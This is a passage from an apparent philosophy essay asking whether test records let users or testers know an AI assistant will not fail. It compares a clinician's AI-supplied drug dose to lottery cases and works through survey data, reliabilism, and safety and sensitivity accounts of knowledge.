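A defender of lottery knowledge could object to the second step. One ticket will win, and nobody can know a falsehood, so the holder would know only of the 999 losing tickets that they will lose. Her belief that the winning ticket will lose would be equally well supported but false. However, multi-premise closure says that whoever knows several claims and competently deduces another from them knows that other claim. Anyone who accepts this principle would have to say that she could combine what she supposedly knows about the 999 losers and learn which ticket will win just by thinking about the odds, which is also absurd.

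Turri objects instead that Hawthorne gives no evidence that people often use parity reasoning, as he claims they do. Turri thinks evidence for such a complicated mental process would be hard to get. This objection counts against the psychological claim, but the argument itself could still be good even if nobody had gone through it before Hawthorne.

### A dose from the assistant

Suppose a clinician asks the assistant for the correct dose of a drug she rarely prescribes. It answers "250 milligrams", which is right, and she would ordinarily say that she now knows the dose. She also knows what the assistant answered, because she can see it on her screen. If the dose is 250 milligrams and the assistant answered "250 milligrams", it follows that the assistant didn't get the dose wrong this time. So if she knows the dose, she seems able to know a no-failure belief about this query. Yet if a colleague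 asked whether she knows that this isn't one of the rare queries on which the assistant errs, and she had only the test record to go on, she would probably hesitate. (Her deduction has two premises, whereas the man with the lottery ticket needed only one, but she can hardly doubt what is on her screen.)

Parity reasoning gives her a reason to hesitate. If she can know that her answer isn't one of the bad ones, it seems that every other user with the same evidence can know this about their own answer. But at a rate of one failure in 2 million queries, some of the day's users will get bad answers.

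Her deduction also gives her no further reason to trust the assistant. She got the dose from the assistant, so her belief about the dose would match its answer even if the answer were wrong. If she knows that the assistant didn't err, she must know it on other grounds, such as its record or an understanding of how it works.

If she concludes that she doesn't know the dose, she would need to explain why she can learn one from a printed drug guide or a pharmacist but not from the assistant. Guides contain occasional misprints, and pharmacists occasionally misspeak. The number of errors can't be the reason if the assistant makes fewer.

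### What people say about lottery tickets

Many philosophers treat it as obvious that ordinary people deny that someone can know a lottery ticket is a loser. Turri and Friedman (2013) tested this in *Winners and losers in the folk epistemology of lotteries* by giving people in the United States short stories online. After each story, participants chose whether the main character "knows" or "only believes" that a ticket is a loser.

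In one story, Lois declines to buy a lottery ticket because she thinks it is a losing one, and it is. Of 45 participants, 91 percent said that she only believed this and didn't know it, although 80 percent said her belief was justified. So most of them can't have denied that she knew it on the grounds that her belief was unjustified.

Another 143 people, split into three groups, read about Ellen, who correctly concludes that her ticket lost. Each group read a different reason for her conclusion.

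| Ellen's reason | Said that she knows | Said there was some chance the ticket had won |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket has a one in 10 million chance of winning | 20% | 88% |
| The news gave another number, and newscasters misreport it one time in 10 million | 66% | 90% |
| The news gave another number | 80% | 39% |

The first two groups read about the same odds of error and were about equally likely to admit that Ellen could have been wrong, but the second group was far more willing to say that she knew. The chance of error therefore can't fully explain the difference. The clinician resembles Ellen watching the news, since she got her answer from a source that is nearly always right. A tester who predicts from the record that the next query will go well resembles Ellen calculating the odds. If people judged the AI cases the same way, they would tend to say that the clinician knows the dose and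 that the tester doesn't know the assistant will get the next query right.

Longer odds against winning don't seem to make people much more willing to say that someone knows his ticket has lost. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2018), in *Lottery judgments*, asked 168 people about Harry, whose ticket has lost. One group began with a raffle in which he had a one in 10,000 chance of winning, and 14 percent said he knew that he had lost. The other group began with a chance of one in 10^80, and 17 percent said he knew, which is not a significant difference. The proportion who called his belief *justified* did rise, from 82 to 97 percent. If this carries over to AI, a developer who reduced the assistant's failure rate from one in a million to one in a trillion would persuade more people that she was justified in believing it would not fail, but hardly any more people that she knew it.

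Some of the reluctance may come from the way people talk about lotteries. The New York lottery used the slogan "Hey, you never know", and Turri and Friedman suspected that their participants were partly repeating a cliché. They told 242 people about Abigail, who looks at the serial number on a ten-dollar bill. A statistician tells her either that the number is 99.999999 percent certain to lose this week's lottery or that it is equally certain not to be Barack Obama's phone number. Half of the lottery group said she knew, compared with 63 percent of the phone group. The difference is small, and the cliché can't explain why even the lottery group was much more likely to say Abigail knew than other participants were to say Ellen knew when she relied on the odds. Still, if people deny knowledge partly because of a cliché about lotteries, that part of their verdict gives no reason to deny knowledge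 about AI systems.

Turri later tested whether people treat statistics about a whole group differently from statistics about one member of it. He asked 209 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a character called Janice knows her lottery ticket is a loser. The average rating was 3.24 when Janice learned that 99 percent of all tickets lose, and 4.62 when she learned from an analysis of her own numbers that they were 99 percent likely to lose. Both groups put the probability that her ticket was a loser at about 98 percent. Turri concludes that people distrust information about a population ("outside" information) and are more willing to trust information about the particular case ("inside" information).

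There are two reasons for caution here. Some participants may have assumed that the lottery wasn't fair, since in a fair lottery no analysis of a ticket's numbers could show anything special about that ticket. Turri also tested a version about whether a beret contained a certain fibre. People given outside information in that version had an average rating of 4.75, above the middle of the scale, so such information doesn't always lead people to deny knowledge.

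A similar distinction applies to evidence about an AI system. The failure rate over 3 million test queries is outside information about the clinician's query. Sampling thousands of answers to the same query, as Angell and colleagues did with harmful requests, would give her inside information. Turri's results suggest that people would be more willing to say she knows the system will not fail if her evidence came from sampling, even if both methods gave the same probability of failure. The surveys don't settle whether people would be right, because they measure how people use the word "know", and a theory of knowledge can conflict with common usage and still be correct.

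### Where chance enters a language model

The chance in a lottery comes from a single draw, but a language model's answer can depend on chance in several ways. The model produces its answer one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a score for each possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

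exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens and T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the software picks tokens with lower scores. Suppose that the clinician's answer depends on one token, that the only serious candidates are "250" and "2500", and that "250" scores 7 points higher. At a temperature of 1, she has about a one in 1,100 chance of getting the wrong dose. At 0.5 the chance is about one in 1.2 million, and at 2 it is about 3 in 100. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

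These probabilities measure how likely each token is to come next, not whether the resulting statement is true. A model can assign 99.9 percent probability to the wrong dose. If "2500" had the higher score, the model would produce the wrong dose every time at a temperature of zero.

At higher temperatures, the software needs random numbers. It usually gets them from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a long sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 that look random. In the example, a number below about 0.9991 produces "250" and a higher one produces "2500". The same seed always gives the same sequence. Software often takes the seed from the computer's clock or from small irregularities in hardware timing.

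The hardware can also affect a model's answer at a temperature of zero. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. The processors that run language models do many additions at once, and the order can depend on the type of processor and on how many other users' queries it is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks higher, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token.

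The user may be the largest source of uncertainty for a tester predicting the next query. Nobody knows what the next user will ask or how she will word it, and Angell and colleagues found that the wording can matter a great deal.

### Whether a seeded system has a chance of failing

Suppose the developers fix the seed and the order of the arithmetic. On a strict view of objective chance, an outcome has a chance between 0 and 1 only if the laws of nature and the state of the world leave it open. On that view, once the clinician has sent her query, "one in 1,100" is only an epistemic probability for someone who doesn't know what output the seed will produce.

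On a looser view, chances can exist even in a deterministic world. People say that a tossed coin has an even chance of landing heads without supposing that the laws of physics leave the result open. Similarly, the assistant could have a one in 1,100 chance of giving the wrong dose, relative to a description that includes the model, the query and the temperature but not the seed. Defenders of this view have to explain why that description is the right one, since adding the seed makes the chance 0 or 1. If the software takes its seed from undetermined physical noise, there is a chance of failure on the strict view too, but only until the software reads the seed.

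Ordinary lotteries raise the same question. The balls in a lottery drum may move deterministically, but a slightly different push would have produced another winner. In *Good reasons for losers*, Spiekermann (2022) argues that the losers of a lottery deserve a true statement that the result "could easily have gone the other way", and he thinks standard lotteries meet this requirement. An assistant that takes its seed from the clock could easily have used another seed if the clinician had pressed the key a moment later. But only about one seed in 1,100 gives the wrong dose, and defenders of the safety condition disagree about whether a failure that rare could *easily* have happened.

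The comparison with lotteries doesn't depend on whether there is an objective chance that the AI system will fail. Ellen's ticket has already lost when she thinks about the odds, so there is no longer any objective chance that it won, yet most participants still denied that she knew it had lost. Parity reasoning doesn't require an objective chance either, because it relies only on how good someone's grounds are for ruling out each case. A developer therefore can't come to know that a system won't fail just by fixing its random seed.

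Fixing the seed does make better evidence possible. If the arithmetic is fixed too, testing an exact query shows how the assistant will answer it in future. A tester who has checked the answer to the clinician's query is like someone who has seen the winning numbers. But this applies only to queries tested word for word, with the same earlier messages in the conversation, and most real queries will differ somewhere.

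### How far the comparison holds

A ticket holder can work out her odds from the number of tickets, while a tester has only an upper limit on the failure rate. If anything, this difference leaves the tester worse off. Exact odds also don't seem necessary for the usual verdict that the ticket holder lacks knowledge, since the story about Lois didn't mention any.

Every ticket in a fair lottery is equally likely to win, whereas some queries are far riskier than others. But parity reasoning requires only that someone's grounds be about equally good in each case. A tester who can't tell the risky queries from the rest has the same grounds for expecting a good answer to each, so the reasoning applies to her. It no longer applies if she discovers that all the serious failures happen on questions about doses. She then has better grounds than before for expecting a good answer when a user asks for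 a poem, and worse grounds when the clinician asks about a drug.

A more important difference is that one of the 1,000 tickets must win, while nothing guarantees that the assistant will ever fail. So nobody could know of every ticket that it will lose, but if the rate claim is true, all 1,000 of a user's no-failure beliefs in a year may well be true. She could accept the first two steps of the parity reasoning and reject the third, saying that, for each of her queries, she can know the assistant won't fail. This is much harder to say about a billion queries, unless the failure rate is extremely low.

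But people also deny knowledge in lotteries that may have no winner. The raffle in Ebert and colleagues' survey had "at most one winning ticket", and few participants thought that Harry knew he had lost. Friedman and Turri report some evidence on the other side in *Is Probabilistic Evidence a Source of Knowledge?* They told 67 people about Mary, who sees a dancing bear in the street and wonders whether it is a person in a suit. When Mary correctly concluded from the odds that the bear was real, 42 percent said that she knew, compared with 74 percent when she looked carefully instead. In their lottery story, only 11 percent ascribed knowledge. People may have ascribed knowledge to Mary more often because nothing in her story required any bear to be a fake, but the stories differ in so many other ways that it's hard to be sure.

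A lottery ticket can win without anything going wrong, whereas a newscaster who reads out the wrong number has made a mistake that calls for an explanation. An AI failure can be of either kind. If "250" has a much higher score and the software happens to draw "2500", every part of the system has worked as designed, and the failure is very much like a winning ticket. If "2500" has the higher score because the model learned from a page with a misplaced decimal point, the failure has a specific cause that somebody could find and correct. This difference is central to normality-based accounts of knowledge, on which it matters whether an error would need a special explanation. It also affects what developers can do, because lowering the temperature makes an unlucky draw of "2500" less likely but makes the wrong dose more likely if "2500" already has the higher score.

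## Reliabilist accounts of knowing that a system will not fail

The clinician ends up with a false belief about the dose whether the assistant drew an unlikely token or learned from a page with a misplaced decimal point. Reliabilists care mainly about how often such false beliefs occur. Reliabilism is therefore promising for anyone who hopes that a clean test record can give knowledge, since the record is evidence about how often the system fails.

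### Process reliabilism

The best-known version is *process reliabilism*, which Goldman (1979) presented in *What Is Justified Belief?* as an account of justification. He observes that ways of forming beliefs that people regard as bad, such as wishful thinking and guesswork, often produce false beliefs, while those they regard as good, such as perception and memory, mostly produce true ones. He proposes that this difference determines whether the resulting beliefs are justified. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in thinking it is a goat than someone who glimpses it from far away, because people make fewer mistakes at close range.

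Goldman thinks that the ordinary concept of justification is too vague to give an exact threshold for how reliable a belief-forming process must be, but that the threshold is clearly below 100 percent, so a justified belief can be false. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable.

Even good reasoning can lead to a false conclusion from false premises, so Goldman sets a slightly different standard for inference. He requires that the premises be justified and that the way of reasoning be *conditionally reliable*, meaning that its conclusions are true often enough when its premises are true. By this standard, the tester is justified in predicting that the assistant will not fail if her beliefs about the test results are justified and predictions of that kind, made from such results, usually come true.

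On a simple reliabilist account, a person knows a claim if it is true, a sufficiently reliable process led her to believe it, and she isn't right by the kind of luck found in Gettier cases.

### The system and the person judging it

An assistant is reliable if it usually gives good answers, while a tester is reliable in judging the assistant if her beliefs about it are usually true. If a poor assistant gives bad answers to 40 percent of queries, a tester who has worked out which kinds of query it gets wrong may still be nearly always right in her predictions. Another tester may be nearly always wrong about an excellent assistant if he predicts each morning that it will get through a billion queries without a failure. Whether either tester is justified depends on the tester's own reliability, and the assistant's reliability matters only because it affects which predictions come true.

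The two are more closely connected for the clinician, who simply believes the dose on her screen and is wrong whenever the assistant is. Even so, Goldman would not count the assistant as part of her belief-forming process, because he tentatively restricts such processes to events inside the believer's nervous system. The assistant is then part of her environment, and its failure rate determines how often trusting it gives her a true belief.

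### How often the tester is right

The tester infers from a clean record that no failure will occur over the next N queries. The *truth ratio* of this method is the proportion of the beliefs it produces that are true. If the assistant's true failure rate is one in 2 million queries and failures are independent, the ratio is (1 − 1/2,000,000)^N.

| No-failure belief | Truth ratio | Share of such beliefs that are false |
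|---|---|---|
| Next query | 99.99995% | 1 in 2 million |
| One user's year (1,000 queries) | 99.95% | 1 in 2,000 |
| One firm's use (100,000 queries) | 95.1% | 1 in 20 |
| One day of the deployment (1 billion queries) | practically 0% | practically all |

A tester who predicted once a second that the system's next answer would not be a failure would make her first mistake after about 23 days, on average. If she used the same record and the same reasoning to predict each morning that the system would not fail that day, she could expect to be wrong every day.

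For a given threshold, the formula also gives the longest run of queries over which the tester can be justified in believing that the system will not fail. With a threshold of 99 percent, it is about 20,000 queries, which covers the user's year but not the firm's use. With a threshold of 95 percent, it is about 103,000, so she is just about justified in her belief about the firm. Since the ordinary threshold is vague, there is no exact number of queries at which she stops being justified.

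These ratios are for one assistant with one failure rate. Goldman leaves open whether to count only actual uses of a method or also realistic possible ones, and either count could include predictions about other systems. Including them makes little difference for beliefs about the next query, but it could matter a great deal for beliefs about the whole day. If a tenth of all systems were unable to fail and the rest had failure rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, nearly every system with a clean record would be unable to fail, and predictions of a day without failures would nearly always be right.

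On the account discussed earlier, a tester needed some reason from outside the tests to think that the system might be unable to fail. A reliabilist requires only that enough systems *are* unable to fail, even if the tester does not know this. Beddor (2026) points out in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* that reliabilism implies that two people can have exactly the same experiences although only one of them has a justified belief. This may be acceptable in a theory of justification, but it gives a developer no way to tell whether her own belief is justified.

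Goldman's rule for inference faces a further difficulty. Suppose the tester combines her beliefs about each of a day's billion queries, as in Kyburg's paradox, and concludes that the assistant will handle them all properly. Each of those beliefs is justified, and the last step is perfectly conditionally reliable, because the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. Goldman's rule therefore makes her justified in expecting no failures that day, although she would not be if she had inferred this directly from the record. He requires every step in a belief's history to be sound, but a billion tiny risks can add up to near-certain error even when every step is sound. A reliabilist could avoid this result by also requiring that the whole route from the record to the conclusion usually lead to truth.

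### Safety claims as knowledge

Kaas and Habli use process reliabilism to explain how developers can know that an AI system is safe. They accept that a justified true belief in a system's safety might be true by chance, so they also require the justification to come from a reliable process, such as reading and understanding the results of safety tests.

Kaas and Habli illustrate their argument with a system that predicts when a patient in intensive care is ready to come off a ventilator. Doctors can harm a patient by removing the breathing tube too early or too late. Somebody first has to decide how many wrong predictions are acceptable, which is a value judgment. Whether the system meets that standard is then a factual question, and they hold that a developer with a good safety case can know the answer.

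Suppose the hospital accepts one wrong prediction in 200. The developers could know that the system meets this standard, which is a claim about its failure rate, while expecting it to misjudge about five of the next 1,000 patients. Kaas and Habli don't argue that anyone can know that no failure will occur. Their reliabilist condition rules out such knowledge for a large deployment, where beliefs that no failure will occur are nearly always false. The condition doesn't rule out knowing that the chatbot assistant will handle its next query properly, since that belief has a truth ratio of 99.99995 percent. But the ratio is this high because the assistant rarely fails, and a system can be acceptably safe while failing far more often.

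Even for rate claims, a tester's 95 percent confidence is different from a truth ratio of 95 percent. Suppose a laboratory tests both kinds of system compared earlier, those that fail once in 500,000 queries and those that fail once in 10 million. If it tests equal numbers of each, about 99.7 percent of the rate claims it accepts will be true. If 99 percent of the systems it tests are of the worse kind, only about 75 percent of the claims it accepts will be true, and the same method may not be reliable enough to justify belief in them.

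Kaas and Habli also discuss why nobody can have *infallible* knowledge that an AI system is safe. One reason is that even the designers may not understand why a neural network gives a particular output. This need not trouble a reliabilist, who thinks a person can form justified beliefs without understanding why her method works. Changes in how people use the system are a more serious problem for the reliabilist, because they can make the method less reliable. Kaas and Habli note that the claim about the ventilator system may no longer hold if another hospital adopts it or if untrained staff use it.

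### The lottery objection

If a truth ratio of 99.9999 percent is high enough for the tester to know that the next answer will be good, it should also be high enough for Ellen, who concluded from the odds that her lottery ticket had lost. Her chance of winning was one in 10 million, so her method has a truth ratio of 99.99999 percent. Her belief is true, and nothing in her case resembles the stopped clock. The simple account therefore implies that she knows, but most philosophers and most of the people surveyed say that she doesn't.

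Raising the threshold doesn't help, because in a large enough lottery the probability that a given ticket will lose exceeds any threshold below 100 percent. A threshold of 100 percent would rule out Ellen's claim to know, but also the tester's and almost everyone else's.

Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, makes the objection more pointed with the example of a factory where exactly one widget in every 1,000 is defective. A lazy inspector stamps every widget "OK" without looking at it. A careful inspector tests each widget with a detector that makes three errors per 1,000 readings. The lazy inspector judges 999 of every 1,000 widgets correctly and the careful one averages 997, yet Adler thinks only the careful inspector can know that a particular widget is fine. He concludes that knowledge and justification can't be a matter of how many true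 beliefs a method produces.

A developer who assumes that each answer is good because of the assistant's record is rather like the lazy inspector. Adler also says that the lazy method is bound to go wrong once in every 1,000 widgets, while the careful inspector could get every one right. The developer is like the careful inspector in this respect, because the assistant is not bound to fail. Adler's two reasons for preferring the careful inspector therefore support opposite conclusions about an AI system.

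### Comesaña's reply

Comesaña argues in *What Lottery Problem for Reliabilism?* that lotteries pose no special problem for reliabilists. He points out that philosophers usually assume three things about someone who correctly believes that her lottery ticket has lost: her belief is justified, she doesn't know that she has lost, and hers isn't a Gettier case. If all three are true, knowledge can't just be justified true belief without Gettier luck, whatever justification turns out to be. Opponents of reliabilism who accept the three assumptions therefore face the same problem.

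This defends reliabilism about *justification* well, but it doesn't help the tester decide whether she has knowledge. If Ellen lacks knowledge despite being right and using a very reliable method, the tester may lack it for the same reason. Some reliabilists require more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, Goldman's 1986 book *Epistemology and Cognition* requires a method to be reliable both across its many uses and in situations closely linked to the one at hand. The second requirement resembles the safety condition.

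Comesaña answers Adler by calculating how likely a widget is to be fine if the detector reads "OK":

(0.999 × 0.997) / (0.999 × 0.997 + 0.001 × 0.003) = 0.999997

The lazy inspector's figure is only 0.999, so the careful inspector's "OK" verdicts are more reliable. Most of the detector's errors are false alarms, and three out of four widgets that it calls defective are fine. Adler gives the same calculation for a third inspector, who deliberately combines the reading with the known defect rate. For a reliabilist, it doesn't matter whether the inspector does the calculation, only how probable her belief really is given her evidence.

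The same calculation shows what a developer would gain by checking every answer. Suppose a second model reviews the assistant's answers, misjudges three in every 1,000 good answers and three in every 1,000 bad ones, and errs independently of the assistant. In a day of a billion queries with 500 bad answers, it would approve 1.5 bad answers on average and reject about 3 million good ones. A user who trusted only approved answers would be misled roughly once in 660 million answers. Even with independent errors, the reviewer would have a 78 percent chance of approving at least one bad answer that day.

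Comesaña's calculation gives the lazy inspector's belief a probability of 0.999, which may still be enough for justification. For those who think that he isn't justified at all, Comesaña offers two other definitions of reliability. On the first, reliability is how much the evidence *raises* the probability of the belief. The lazy inspector's evidence doesn't raise it at all, because the probability was 0.999 from the start. On the second, meant for cases with no starting probability, reliability is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of having the evidence if the belief is true divided by the probability of having it if the belief is false. For the lazy inspector this ratio is 1, since he would have the same evidence whether or not the widget was defective. For the careful inspector it is 0.997/0.003, or about 332.

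On these definitions, the verdict on the tester depends on the kind of probability involved. If the assistant has a fixed objective chance of failing on each query, a clean record is equally likely whether the next answer will be good or bad, so her likelihood ratio is 1, the same as the lazy inspector's. If the probabilities are epistemic and she starts with a uniform prior, the record raises the probability of a good next answer from one half to more than 99.9999 percent, giving a likelihood ratio of about 3 million.

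Comesaña uses objective probability in his reply to Adler, but in *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?* he argues that a theory combining reliability with evidence needs epistemic probability. Using epistemic probability would help the tester, but it would also help a ticket holder who has no idea how many tickets there are and then learns that there are 10 million. Neither kind of probability gives the tester knowledge while denying it to the ticket holder. To be in a better position than the ticket holder, the tester would need evidence about the particular answer, like the evidence the careful inspector has about each widget.

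### The generality problem

Truth ratios belong to types of process, and any actual process belongs to many types. Goldman recognized this difficulty, and Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that reliabilists have no good way to solve it. They describe a woman who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. She is identifying a tree by sight, but also identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window. People are usually good at the first and bad at the second, since most solid obstructions aren't transparent. Until reliabilists say which type counts, their theory doesn't imply anything about whether her belief is justified.

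Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million overall, but to one in 500 questions about doses for children with kidney disease. (If these questions make up one query in 2,000, they account for all the failures.) The clinician asks such a question and believes the answer, which is correct. She is trusting the assistant, which leads to a false belief one time in a million, and more specifically trusting it about doses for children with kidney disease, which leads to a false belief one time in 500. If justification requires at least 99.9 percent reliability, her belief is justified on the first description and unjustified on the second.

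Narrower types create another problem. If the assistant always gives the same answer to the clinician's exact query, then trusting it on that query has a truth ratio of either 100 percent or zero. Her belief would be justified exactly when it was true, so justification would add nothing to truth. Conee and Feldman raise a similar objection using the example of a man who identifies an elm by counting the notches on a leaf and applying some silly numerology. If only elms have leaves with exactly those notches, the narrow type is perfectly reliable, and he would count as being as well justified as an expert.

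Conee and Feldman require a general rule for choosing types, so that reliabilists can't pick whichever type gives the verdict they want. Reliabilists therefore can't choose the kidney-disease class just because the clinician seems to be taking a serious risk. A rule such as "use the narrowest class for which good statistics exist" would be general, but it would make her justification depend on which studies other people happen to have done.

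The tester has the same problem. The truth ratios in the table assume that predicting one query and predicting a billion are different types of process. If both count as "predicting no failure from a clean record", then a tester who makes a million next-query predictions and one whole-day prediction will be right more than 99.999 percent of the time. Her belief about the whole day would then be justified even though it is almost certainly false. Goldman tentatively suggests that process types should not be restricted to beliefs with a particular content, which seems to favor this broad type.

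Comesaña defines the process type by the claim believed and the evidence for it. Predictions about one query and predictions about a billion queries then belong to different types. The definition also gives a sensible result for the clinician, because her evidence includes the fact that her question is about a child with kidney disease. But her evidence also includes the question's exact wording, and if the assistant always gives the same answer to that wording, the objective probability of an error is again 0 or 1.

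Epistemic probability avoids this result because it can stay at one in 500 for someone who can't tell whether this particular answer is wrong. But Goldman wanted to explain justification without terms that already involve the strength of evidence, and he specifically excluded "probable" in the epistemic sense. Beddor is cautiously optimistic about combining reliabilism with an account of evidence, although he thinks many attempts either fail to solve reliabilism's problems or lose what made it attractive.

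The choice of type would matter much less if the assistant were reliable under every plausible description of the query. If it failed on only one in a million questions about children with kidney disease, the clinician's belief would be justified whichever of the two classes counted. But by the rule of three, to show a failure rate that low, developers would need a separate 3 million tests without a failure for each kind of query that might matter.

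## Accounts on which knowledge must be safe from error

Reliabilists have to choose a class of queries before they can say how often the clinician would go wrong by trusting the assistant. Defenders of the safety condition ask instead whether she could easily have been wrong on this occasion. A low failure rate doesn't settle whether she could, because a rare error can still come very close to happening.

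### Three versions of the condition

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the three main defenders of the safety condition state it differently. Ernest Sosa says a belief is safe if it would be true were the person to hold it, which he takes to require that it be true in every close world where she forms it by the method she actually used. Timothy Williamson also allows no error in any close world. Duncan Pritchard requires the belief to be true in all the *very* close worlds, but only in most of the other close ones. All three ignore worlds where she forms no belief, so it doesn't matter if the clinician could easily have been called away before she read the answer.

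Safety theorists also disagree about which errors count. Sosa considers only errors about the same claim, while Pritchard and Williamson also count false beliefs in other claims that the person forms by the same method. Suppose Pat draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. The first card says that oranges are fruits, and the second says that America is a province of Australia. Pat's belief about oranges is true in every close world, so it is safe on Sosa's account. It is not safe on Pritchard's or Williamson's, because Pat could easily have drawn the other card first and formed a false belief by the same method. Williamson goes further than Pritchard and also counts errors about similar claims that the person reaches by similar methods.

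Suppose the clinician's assistant correctly answers "250 milligrams" but could easily have answered "2500". In the worlds where it answers "2500", she believes that the dose is 2500 instead of 250. The right dose of a drug doesn't easily vary, so her actual belief is true in every close world in which she holds it. Her belief is therefore safe on Sosa's version, even though she got the right answer by luck. Only a version that counts errors about other claims can explain why she doesn't know the dose.

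Beliefs that a system will not fail don't have this problem. She would believe "the assistant will get this right" whichever answer it was about to give, so if the assistant could easily have erred, that belief could easily have been false.

### Nozick's sensitivity condition

The safety condition is easy to confuse with Robert Nozick's older *sensitivity* condition. Under the sensitivity condition, a person knows a claim only if she would not have believed it, by the same method, had it been false. To apply it, we look at the nearest worlds in which the claim is false, however far away they are.

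If the assistant were about to give a bad answer, the tester would have the same clean record and would still expect a good one. Her belief is therefore insensitive, and on Nozick's account nobody can know from a test record alone that a system will not fail. The clinician's belief about the dose may well be sensitive, because if the right dose had been different, the drug guides would have been different, and presumably so would the answer of an assistant trained on them. She could then know the dose without knowing that the assistant got it right, even though she can see its answer on her screen. Results of this kind led Nozick to reject the principle about deduction.

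Defenders of the safety condition can accept that principle. If there is no close world in which the assistant gives her a wrong dose, she can know both the dose and that the assistant didn't err.

### Why a losing ticket is not safe

Pritchard uses the safety condition to explain why a ticket holder doesn't know that she will lose. Her ticket would win if a few balls fell differently in the machine and everything else stayed the same. Her belief is therefore false in a very close world, no matter how many tickets there are. Ochoa (2025), in *Safety, Lotteries, and Failures of the Imagination*, points out that this explanation needs only two assumptions: that the distance of a world doesn't depend on how likely it is, and that the difference between losing and winning is small enough.

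A newspaper may be more likely to misprint the winning number than a ticket is to win. But Pritchard thinks quite a lot would have to go wrong for a newspaper with careful editors to misprint it, so someone who reads that she lost can know it. This fits most people's verdict that Ellen knew when she heard the result on the news but not when she relied on the odds.

It isn't clear that a misprint takes a larger change than a lottery win. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a typesetting glitch may require much less to be different than seven particular balls dropping into place. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* also disputes Pritchard's claim that possible worlds explain these cases better than probabilities do. If people judge a world to be distant only because they already think the newspaper reader knows, its distance can't explain why she knows.

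### The clinician's next query

In the earlier case, the software reads its seed from the clock, and about one seed in 1,100 gives "2500". The clinician gets the right answer, but she could easily have pressed the key a moment later and got another seed. This seems as small a change as a few balls falling differently. If it is, there is a very close world in which she gets the wrong dose, and her belief that the assistant would get it right is unsafe on all three versions.

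Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would make the wrong dose more than 1,000 times rarer, but a change of seed alone could still produce it. If closeness depends on the size of the change, the developers would have made the assistant much more reliable without making her belief safe. Williamson might avoid this result, since he suggests that a world may not be close because an event in it goes against a trend. A bad draw after a million good ones could count as such an event. But a winning ticket also goes against a trend of losing tickets, and Williamson denies that a ticket holder can know from the odds that she will lose.

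In a second case, her belief is safe. The developers have set the software to ignore any token with a probability below 1 percent, and many systems have some cutoff of this kind. "2500" has a probability of less than 0.1 percent, so no seed can produce it. Suppose also that "250" remains by far the most probable answer however she words the question and whatever they discussed earlier, because every drug guide in the assistant's training data gave the same figure. The assistant would then get the dose wrong only if its training had gone quite differently. There is no close world in which that happens, at least if the developers didn't come close to using a corrupted set of guides.

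The hardest cases involve paraphrases. Suppose the cutoff is in place and her exact words lead to "250" with every seed, but "2500" would have been more probable than "250" if she had used the drug's brand name. Once typed, her query had no chance of getting a wrong answer, but if she might just as easily have typed the brand name, her belief that the assistant would get her question right was unsafe. A colleague who always uses generic names, or whose hospital software fills in the name automatically, could not easily have gone wrong in this way. So whether a paraphrase counts as close depends partly on the user and the interface. The same goes for earlier messages in the conversation. A question about another patient might easily have come first, but a page of random characters probably would not have.

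Someone could object that asking in different words is a different method, so the paraphrase is irrelevant. Williamson does distinguish methods very finely. He thinks that inferring that someone is married from her ring is one method if she reliably wears it and another if she doesn't, even if the observer can't tell which is true. Similarly, trusting the assistant about a well-documented drug might be a different method from trusting it about an obscure one. But if every wording were its own method, any correct answer from an assistant with fixed outputs would be safe, even if the clinician had almost used a wording that would have produced a wrong answer. This is the generality problem again, and Williamson accepts that his account faces it too.

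### Robustness in the single judgement

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh 2023) applies the safety condition to AI systems. Vandenburgh argues that a low error rate is enough to justify believing a system's outputs, but that people *know* an output is correct only if that particular judgement is also robust, meaning it would not have been wrong if things had gone slightly differently. He thinks we should trust a system only if we are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

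Vandenburgh's main example is a model that looks for Covid in chest x-rays. Its developers took their Covid and healthy images from different collections, which also differed in how much space they showed above the patient's shoulders. The model learned to use that space as a clue. It does very well in testing, and may even do fairly well in a hospital, but some of its correct diagnoses could have been wrong if the patient had stood a few centimetres lower. He reports that DeGrave and colleagues tested similar models on images that combined healthy lungs with the background of a Covid patient's x-ray, and that the models did worse.

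Relying on an irrelevant feature makes a judgement unsafe only when changing that feature could lead to an error. Vandenburgh, for example, describes a program that uses an irrelevant input in its calculation but gives the right answer whatever that input is.

Vandenburgh shows that comparing inputs mathematically can mislead developers about how close two situations are. If a patient stands slightly lower, nearly every pixel of the x-ray may change, though the situation is very similar. Conversely, a hacker could replace a healthy patient's x-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's. The model would then receive the same image as it did for the Covid patient, even though much would have to be different for this to happen.

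The safety of a judgement can also depend on where people use the system. Suppose the model mistakes SARS for Covid. Its correct Covid diagnoses can be safe where SARS is almost unknown. But Vandenburgh thinks even the correct ones are unsafe in a hospital with many SARS patients, because the patient could easily have had SARS. He treats deliberate attacks the same way. Attackers can change some models' answers by altering a single pixel, but people can also be fooled, for example by a mule painted to look like a zebra. He thinks the possibility of such a trick prevents knowledge only where someone is likely enough to carry it out.

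Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility counts as close if its probability, given the model's output, is above a certain threshold. This works well for SARS, but it can't fully explain lotteries. If *only* possibilities above the threshold were close, a win in a large enough lottery would be distant, and the ticket holder's belief would be safe. The clinician's belief would also be safe if the assistant failed on one query in 2 million. Someone who wants to deny knowledge in both cases needs another reason to treat very improbable errors as close.

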